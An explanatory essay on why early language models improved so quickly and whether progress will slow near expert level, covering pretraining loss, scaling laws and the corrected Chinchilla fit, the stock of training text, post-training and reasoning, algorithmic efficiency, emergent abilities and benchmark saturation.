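# Why early language models improved so quickly, and whether progress slows near expert level

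## The argument and its terms

Large language models are computer programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Around 2020 the best of them struggled to keep a single paragraph coherent. By 2023 they could write passable student essays on request. One argument in AI forecasting is that the first models improved so fast because the early improvements were easy to get. A book that a publisher would accept on its merits is a much bigger piece of work than an essay. On this view, models will take longer to progress from essays to such books, and investors may lose patience before that happens.

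Set out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Early releases of language models brought large gains that anyone could see.
2. Those gains were the cheap ones.
3. The step from a passable essay to a publishable book is larger than the step from incoherent text to the essay.
4. The book will therefore take more releases than the essay did.
5. Funders judge by visible gains, and they may withdraw before the book arrives.

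A release is a model that a developer makes available under a new name or version number. "Publishable" work here means expert-level work, the kind a qualified professional would accept from a colleague.

The "therefore" requires another assumption. A longer road takes more releases only if later releases cover no more ground than the early ones did. If developers spend more on each model or have learned better methods, they could cover a longer distance in fewer releases. "Cheap" is also ambiguous. It could mean that developers spent little money, or that they used up the easy ideas and the readily available online text. One can accept either claim without the other.

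Calling one step larger than another requires a common scale. The computer scientist Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, doubts that anyone can measure "human level" on a single axis, and the distance from essay to book has the same problem. A book takes perhaps several hundred times as many hours of skilled human work as an essay. But incoherent text takes no skill, so the step from incoherent text to an essay has no obvious length when measured in those hours.

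### How developers make and measure a model

Developers build a language model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text and code into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other techniques in the field harness an intelligence that comes from this one process.

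Developers track pretraining by its loss, the average error in predicting text that they held back from training, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other token in the text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, and a probability of 1 contributes 0, so a model tested on just the first two cases would have a loss of about 1.5. This loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to the loss, here about 4.5, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between.

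Loss cannot fall to zero, because no predictor could foresee every word of a text. Reducible loss is the part that more computation, more data or better methods could still remove, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Mint's *Explained* reported in November 2026 that Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that minimum, while each small drop brings a bigger jump in ability. If he is right, models could improve faster than before even as the loss curve flattens.

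Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. Post-training is all the training that follows. The developer trains the model to imitate good answers, and also uses reinforcement learning, which means letting the model try tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well. Customers then send requests to the finished model, which often runs inside a harness, software that lets it search, run code or edit files. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also had models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This method, called inference scaling, improves answers by using more computation when the model runs, and it does not change the pretraining loss.

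Computation, or compute, costs money at every stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, that a developer used to train a model. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its compute, data and size.

Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure abilities that a loss figure doesn't show, such as whether a model can draft a contract. Once models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, a better model can't score much higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 managed a non-trivial score had reached that point before GPT-5 came out. This makes it hard to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a single test.

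### Who has made the argument, and who has denied it

People have mostly argued for the parts of this argument separately. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, published in Second Thoughts in 2023, Steve Newman made an early case that models would take a long time to progress to writing a book. He wrote that engineers discover the size of some problems only as they solve the easier pieces. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its makers can find out about windblown rubbish, and cope with rubbish before it drives far enough to meet fire crews. The essays and exams that models had mastered were all tasks that a qualified person could do in one short pass without revising. Newman compared this progress to a tennis player winning Wimbledon after the French Open, which brings the player no closer to winning the Tour de France, and he warned against expecting large, open-ended creative work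 to follow.

Nathan Lambert had just finished a textbook on post-training when he asked, in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* (2026), why models had stagnated at writing while improving rapidly at coding and mathematics. Based on how things stood in 2024, he had half expected to look foolish for publishing a non-fiction book.

The claim that the easy gains had run out became a public dispute in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. A summary from DeepLearning.AI, *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, cites unnamed Google employees who described disappointing results despite more data and processing power, and reports that Anthropic's largest planned model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had fallen behind schedule. According to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, something like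 superintelligence seemed plausible if these setbacks were temporary and bigger models kept improving for a few more generations. Otherwise, the companies faced a much harder task.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was somewhat pessimistic in December. "The low-hanging fruit is gone. The hill is steeper," he told a conference, though he did not dismiss scaling, according to Landymore's *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over*. TechRadar's *Google CEO expects AI development to slow down in 2025* contrasted his forecast with that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly suggested that no slowdown was coming. TIME quoted Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dismissing such doubts: "At every stage of scaling, there are always arguments." Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told TIME that each tenfold increase in scale takes new innovations, but that this does not mean progress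 slows overall.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, took neither side. They argued that it was too early to conclude that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4 and its rivals had used most of the readily available data, so further progress would take new ideas, but outsiders had no evidence that developers had tried many such ideas and failed. A company might be withholding a large model because it performed disappointingly or because there were technical faults in training. Willison (2024), a programmer who praised the essay, gave the doubters' best reason, which was that none of the big laboratories had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4.

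Narayanan and his two co-authors also doubted what industry insiders said about scaling. Ilya Sutskever had an incentive to promote it while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, and to play it down once he led a start-up with far less capital. By the same reasoning, the denials from Altman and Amodei are less credible too. The three expected inference scaling to help where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics, but found it hard to see how it could improve prose much.

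In *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, Ruthenis expected pretraining to keep producing improvements, but in ways that had less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. Ruthenis avoided the word "plateau" and predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, with the pattern continuing through GPT-6. Ruthenis also argued that the companies need excitement to keep investment coming and can sustain it for a very long time, so the post gives no year for the bubble to burst. Ruthenis said that further advances might overturn the whole forecast.

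Carlini, writing the same month and about to start a job at Anthropic, thought that within three to five years models might outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work, or might just get cheaper and somewhat better. As a precedent for the disappointing case, he cited NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within another five and never recovered. AI investors who tire of hype without tangible benefits could also cut funding, stalling a technology that could have improved further. This would produce the delay the argument predicts, even if the technical half of the argument were wrong.

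By January 2026, most parts of the argument had appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. The actor Ben Affleck told Rogan that "the line went up very steeply and it's now sort of leveling off", that models write badly because they tend toward the average, and that grand promises serve to justify valuations. He said GPT-5 was about 25 percent better than GPT-4 but took four times the electricity and data. He didn't say how he measured the improvement, so the 25 percent figure has no definite meaning. Siegler, in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*, transcribed the remarks and agreed that further gains would cost more, but thought Affleck was too dismissive of what the tools can do.

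Some of the bluntest denials of a slowdown came in November 2026, after OpenAI published loss figures for its models. Raschka took the figures as support for his view that pretraining has not plateaued. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) described a speed-up. But late in the same year, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular charts badly overstate what models can do in real work.

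### Four meanings of "slower"

Raschka and Naam can both be right, because they are not measuring the same thing. "Slower" has four common meanings in this debate.

Ruthenis measured progress per release, by how much each named model improved on the last. This unit is unreliable because developers choose which models to name and when, and a higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a bigger model. For example, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training.

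Forecasters measure progress per year, regardless of model names, with combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

A third way is to compare the gain with the resources used to achieve it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for this in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. The best-known scaling charts have logarithmic axes, so each equal step to the right multiplies the resources instead of adding to them. Error appears to fall steadily on these charts, with no diminishing returns, but each further reduction can take much more resources than the last.

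Progress can also mean what users perceive, which depends on what they ask for. Someone who only wants a polite email got a good one from GPT-4 and may see no gain in any later model, while a mathematician sees a large one. Users can also perceive more progress than there was. Ruthenis suspected that one update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had only given it a more pleasant personality, though people reported that it felt much smarter.

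These can differ widely. Suppose a developer's first model scores 20 out of 100 on a benchmark, and two more models follow.

| | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the previous release | 24 | 6 |
| Score | 50 | 65 |
| Points gained per release | 30 | 15 |
| Points gained per year | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of development | $100 million | $40 million |
| Points gained per $10 million | 3 | 3.75 |
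| Users who notice an improvement | 70% | 20% |

Progress per release has halved, and most users are unimpressed by the third model, but progress per year has doubled and progress per dollar has risen slightly. A journalist could use correct numbers from this table to report either a slowdown or a speed-up.

The five premises switch between these meanings. The claim about cheap gains concerns dollars, while the forecast for the book concerns releases. Investors measure their wait in years and judge progress by what they and their customers notice. If the book were ten releases away, it would take twenty years at the spacing of the second model and five at the spacing of the third. So someone who accepts that the book will take many more releases must still estimate how quickly those releases will come before concluding that investors will give up first.

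## Why the first models improved so quickly

In Pachocki's account, GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 (2020) could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 (2022) could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 (2023) could work through a problem in writing before answering it. OpenAI used about 11,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had used for GPT-2. Over the same four years, developers also learned to divide computation better between model size and training text, collected text that no one had trained on before, and taught models to follow instructions. Developers can repeat some of these steps but not others.

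### More computing, from a small base

A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to a little over 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

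Epoch AI has estimated training compute for hundreds of models. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its estimates and the publication dates.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163 | about 50-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 4.5-fold |
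| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 3.9-fold |

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was the biggest of the three and took the least time. OpenAI could make it because language models had been using very little compute by the standards of other AI research. In October 2019 DeepMind published a version of AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II, that had taken about 58 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Laboratories already knew how to train models at that scale and only had to do it with text. This catch-up could happen only once, and Epoch AI finds that it ended around mid-2020, when the largest language models matched the training compute of the largest AI systems of any kind. It finds that their compute grew about fivefold a year after that.

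Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives the fivefold growth rate, which amounts to roughly 10,000-fold growth since 2020. Developers have sustained it with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects developers to exhaust this source around 2027. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can finish sooner with better equipment. Once runs reach that limit, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate.

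These compute estimates vary in quality. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and data, so anyone can check that figure. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from reports of the hardware and how long it ran. For some other models, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one table and 6.4 × 10²⁵ in another, so the increase from GPT-4 was either tenfold or threefold. Errors of this size hardly matter for the early increases, which were very large, but they can change conclusions about the later, smaller ones.

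Developers have also become less willing to put their computing into one very large pretraining run. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told the magazine that such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible.

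Raw training compute explains much of the improvement up to GPT-4 but much less of what came after. Although OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under five times the estimate for GPT-4, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had used more compute.

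### What the scaling laws predict

More computing would have been a poor purchase if nobody knew what it would buy. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Most were Transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since. The team found that loss fell in a regular way as compute rose:

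L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that the team fitted to its results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, however large the run already is. Because the pattern held across a more than millionfold range of compute, a developer could train small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. The formula cannot hold forever, because under it, loss would keep falling toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their results but wrote that the curve must flatten eventually.

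Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published a formula with a floor. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, varying size and data separately, and fitted this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the lowest possible loss.
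- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text. B and β do the same jobs for data.

The last two terms together make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants incorrectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Chinchilla Scaling* when they tried to repeat the calculation. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit differed from the original by far more than chance could explain. The original team had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early, and one of its lead authors confirmed this. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which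 was enough to make the predictions inaccurate.

| | Original (2022) | Corrected (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Increase in compute that halves the reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The last two rows follow from the constants above them. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, since compute is about 6 × N × D. The choice that gives the lowest loss makes N grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half, and a hundred times the compute should go into a model about ten times larger with about ten times the text. Substituting these values into the formula makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, which gives:

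reducible loss = k / C^(αβ/(α+β))

Here k is another constant. With the original exponent of 0.155, a hundredfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by 100^0.155, or about 2. The reduction depends only on the ratio of the new budget to the old one, so halving the loss again takes another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original compute.

Suppose a training run that uses one unit of compute leaves a reducible loss of 0.40, and the loss halves with every 100-fold increase in compute. A run of 100 units then brings it to 0.20, a run of 10,000 units to 0.10 and a run of a million units to 0.05. The step from 0.40 to 0.20 takes 99 extra units, while the step from 0.10 to 0.05 is a quarter of the size and takes 990,000. With the corrected constants, the loss halves with every 49-fold increase, but each halving still takes far more compute than the one before.

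With the corrected constants and an ideal division of compute between model size and training text, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.44 for GPT-2's compute, 0.18 for GPT-3's, 0.08 for GPT-4's and 0.05 for Grok 4's. These figures are illustrative, because the companies did not train their models this way and the formula comes from much smaller runs. They still show that much of the available reduction in loss came early, when each unit of compute clearly reduced loss by more. The figures don't measure ability, which may improve a great deal with a small drop in loss, as Pachocki expects.

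The formula also exposed a mistake that had been wasting compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed that advice, and most of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The mistake came partly from how the team had measured loss. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses partway through long runs, before that reduction was complete, and these losses were higher than a shorter run with a complete reduction would have produced.

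Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited text adds 0.13. For Chinchilla the two terms are about 0.08 each, so its reducible loss is 0.16, compared with 0.18 for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run because it was smaller. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later researchers reproduced the finding and that it holds even after sizable disturbances to the data. Rebalancing model size and training text improved results without extra training compute, but developers can correct this mistake only once.

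### The stock of unused text

The early developers also had an almost untouched supply of text. For their 2020 experiments, Kaplan and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 23 billion tokens in total. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens the same year. By 2024 Meta was training the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 650 times as many as in the Reddit collection. People had already written this text for other reasons, so the developers only had to gather and clean it.

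The Chinchilla result led developers to use up the available text faster. The older advice was to train on about 3.5 times as much text when compute increased a hundredfold, and the newer advice was to train on ten times as much. A common rule of thumb from that work is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run with Grok 4's compute would need about 40 trillion tokens, and a run with a hundred times more compute would need 400 trillion.

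Some models are trained on much more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of customers may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer costs less to produce.

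*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public human-written text. It projected that the largest training sets would match the stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept giving models more text than the rule suggests. The range is wide because the size of the stock and future demand are both uncertain. That period has now begun.

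If the text ran out, larger models alone would bring smaller and smaller gains. Under the corrected formula, a developer with only 15 trillion tokens could never bring the reducible loss below 0.03, even with an infinitely large model. That limit assumes that the model reads each token once and that the quality of the text doesn't improve. Villalobos and colleagues thought that text written by models, training on other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token might all allow further progress. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, dates the industry's shift in this direction to 2024, when the major laboratories began to rely more on synthetic data and to choose their mixture of sources more carefully. Developers can keep making new data, but this takes more work than collecting the first few trillion tokens, which already existed.

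### Teaching models to answer

A model fresh from pretraining might respond to a request for an essay with a list of similar essay questions, because such lists are common online. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which the model imitates good answers, corrects this. Developers can then ask people to compare the model's answers, and use the comparisons to train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning uses those predictions as its score, so the original model learns to write answers that people like.

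Training a model to follow instructions took hardly any extra computing. Epoch AI estimates 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 3.2 × 10²³ for InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions by January 2022. Its estimates for PaLM, Google's largest model of that year, and the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM are the same to two significant figures. Users still saw a very large change. Raschka credits learning from human ratings with producing the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The chat window added to the effect, because people who had never written a prompt for GPT-3 could now ask for what they wanted.

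Much of that change came from making the model's existing abilities easier to use. Developers can still improve how well a model follows instructions, but going from ignoring requests to answering them was a one-time gain. As Raschka points out, people also have to write or judge the replies, which adds cost and limits how far developers can expand this kind of training.

GPT-4 had also shown some step-by-step reasoning before developers trained for it. In January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version of the training method in its R1 paper. A program checks the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems, and reinforcement learning uses the results as its score. DeepSeek said this extra training cost $294,000, on top of about $5 million for the base model's final training run.

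Post-training and reasoning improved models a lot at little cost. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, IT之家 reports. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from OpenAI's published losses that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The first cheap gains were therefore followed by another set of cheap gains, which the argument does not account for.

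The switch to reasoning was a one-time change, but developers can keep adding problems and computing power to this kind of training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in 2025 that there was still "a lot of low-hanging fruit in reasoning". Transformer also cited Epoch researchers who doubted that spending on post-training could keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, because the cost was already approaching that of pretraining. According to Raschka, developers were applying the method mainly to mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answer. This also limits the method's use for the book, because no program can measure whether a chapter is good.

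### Whether better methods can replace the early gains

People who doubt that the easy gains are gone mainly argue that methods keep improving. Researchers measure this improvement as algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If efficiency triples, a developer can spend $10 million on computing to train a model that used to cost $30 million, or spend the same $30 million and get a better model.

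*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or improved roughly threefold a year. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the halving time of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to annual improvements of about 250-fold and 1.6-fold. Raffel still used the eight-month figure in *When will language models be good enough?* (July 2026). He contrasted it with the exponential growth in investment that scaling requires, and suggested that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough.

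A later analysis makes the steady rate look doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) broke the improvement down by cause and found a total gain of about 3,360-fold, whereas earlier literature implied about 22,000-fold over ten years. At the scale of 2023 training runs, replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer accounted for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the rest, a factor of 3.7. On this account, efficiency improved in rare jumps separated by long periods of refinement. Both big jumps came before GPT-4, so even algorithmic progress, which is supposed to continue, has come mostly from events that may not recur soon.

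Better methods also saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by modern standards, they may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. Part of the apparent gain from better methods therefore comes from larger compute budgets, and that part would shrink if budgets stopped growing.

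Progress through small refinements can still be fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train the same small model to the same standard in the least time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further one percent takes about 16 hours of skilled work, most of it on ideas that fail. The contest is good evidence that many small improvements can add up to a large one, but weaker evidence about frontier models, because a method's value can change greatly with scale.

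If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple its efficiency each year, a developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A hundredfold increase then takes about 20 months, compared with 34 from compute growth alone. With efficiency growth at the bottom of the 2024 interval, it takes 27 months. The reducible loss can therefore keep halving at a steady pace, even though each halving requires a hundred times as much effective compute as the last. That pace depends on continued spending, and each halving removes less loss than the one before.

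AI systems may now be speeding up the search for better methods. METR studied research at Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. OpenAI, however, attributes its improved pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

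AI agents achieved much less on the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR could count every cost. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively. At the volunteers' estimated rate of $2,500 per percent, people would have achieved either gain for less than $4,000.

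## Why steady improvement looked like jumps

Pretraining loss fell so regularly that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But users would find models useless for a task one year and good at it the next, while other releases seemed to change nothing. Much of this unevenness comes from how people score a model's work, and some from how companies space their releases.

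### Tasks that need every step to be right

A computer program with one broken part out of ten may not run at all. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰, which is about 3 percent at p = 0.7 and about 60 percent at p = 0.95. Making the model about a third more reliable at each step therefore makes it about twenty times more likely to complete the task.

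The same calculation relates the success rate to the loss. A step that the model gets right with probability p adds −ln p to the total loss, so a model with an average loss of L per step gets all ten steps right with probability e^(−10L). The table below applies this formula to the earlier example, in which loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Average loss per step | Success at one step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps |
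|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 million | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 8% |

The biggest fall in loss, from 0.40 to 0.20, raises success at the ten-step task by only 12 percentage points. The fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is a quarter of the size but raises success by 24 points. Someone who tested only the hundred-step task would see no progress across the first three rows and might conclude that the model would never succeed at it.

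Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. A model can repair mistakes by checking its work, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But if it misreads the question at the start, it may get every later step wrong.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted such an ability. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. In another, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

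Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of these jumps. When they rescored the arithmetic results by counting how many tokens of each answer would need correcting, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. They also gave the small models many more questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough questions, the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the right option first. The researchers also chose scoring rules harsh enough to make ordinary image-processing networks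 seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, and that loss on some of their tasks had kept falling while the scores stayed flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer.

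Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On several tasks, including MMLU, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The same happened with smoother scoring rules, so the choice of rule can't explain every threshold. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found another source of irregularity in multiple-choice tests. A model may steadily raise the probability it gives to the right answer and still be marked wrong if one wrong answer remains more probable.

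Some jumps are predictable with the right measurement. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which turns p¹⁰ into 10 ln p and removes much of the curve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and measured how much earlier in scaling the models began to succeed. In some cases, they could predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would succeed without the extra training.

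All-or-nothing scoring is often right for someone who wants working software. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's score can jump without a jump in its underlying ability, but the user still goes from having no working program to having one. Early models crossed many such thresholds in a short time. The premise that they improved quickly is therefore true, since the gains were large and easy to see, but those gains are weak evidence that the models' underlying ability was improving unusually fast.

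### Why scores flatten near the top

On most benchmarks, scores plotted against ability form an S-curve. They start near zero, or near the guessing rate, because even the easiest questions are too hard. They climb quickly once ability matches the difficulty of typical questions, then flatten when only the hardest ones remain. Epoch AI notes that scores near 0 or 100 percent are poor evidence of which of two models is more capable, because a wide range of abilities produces nearly the same score.

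The next table uses invented numbers for four models on an easy benchmark and a hard one. Each model is more capable than the last by the same amount.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 1% |
| Second model | 88% | 5% |
| Third model | 98% | 27% |
| Fourth model | 99.8% | 73% |

The models improved by equal steps, but progress appears to stop on the easy benchmark and to accelerate on the hard one, so neither benchmark alone shows how fast the models improved.

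The blog post *Embrace the Logarithms* reports that MMLU scores rose by about 20 points in 18 months, from roughly 70 percent in early 2023 to 88 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and then by only two points in the next 18 months, to 90 percent for GPT-5. It correctly explains that scores flatten because a test has a ceiling, but mistakenly concludes that models themselves have stopped improving quickly, and advises software companies to stop counting on the next model. Its data should also be treated with caution, since it reports scores above 100 percent on another exam.

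Testers can write harder benchmarks, though this takes time and money. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

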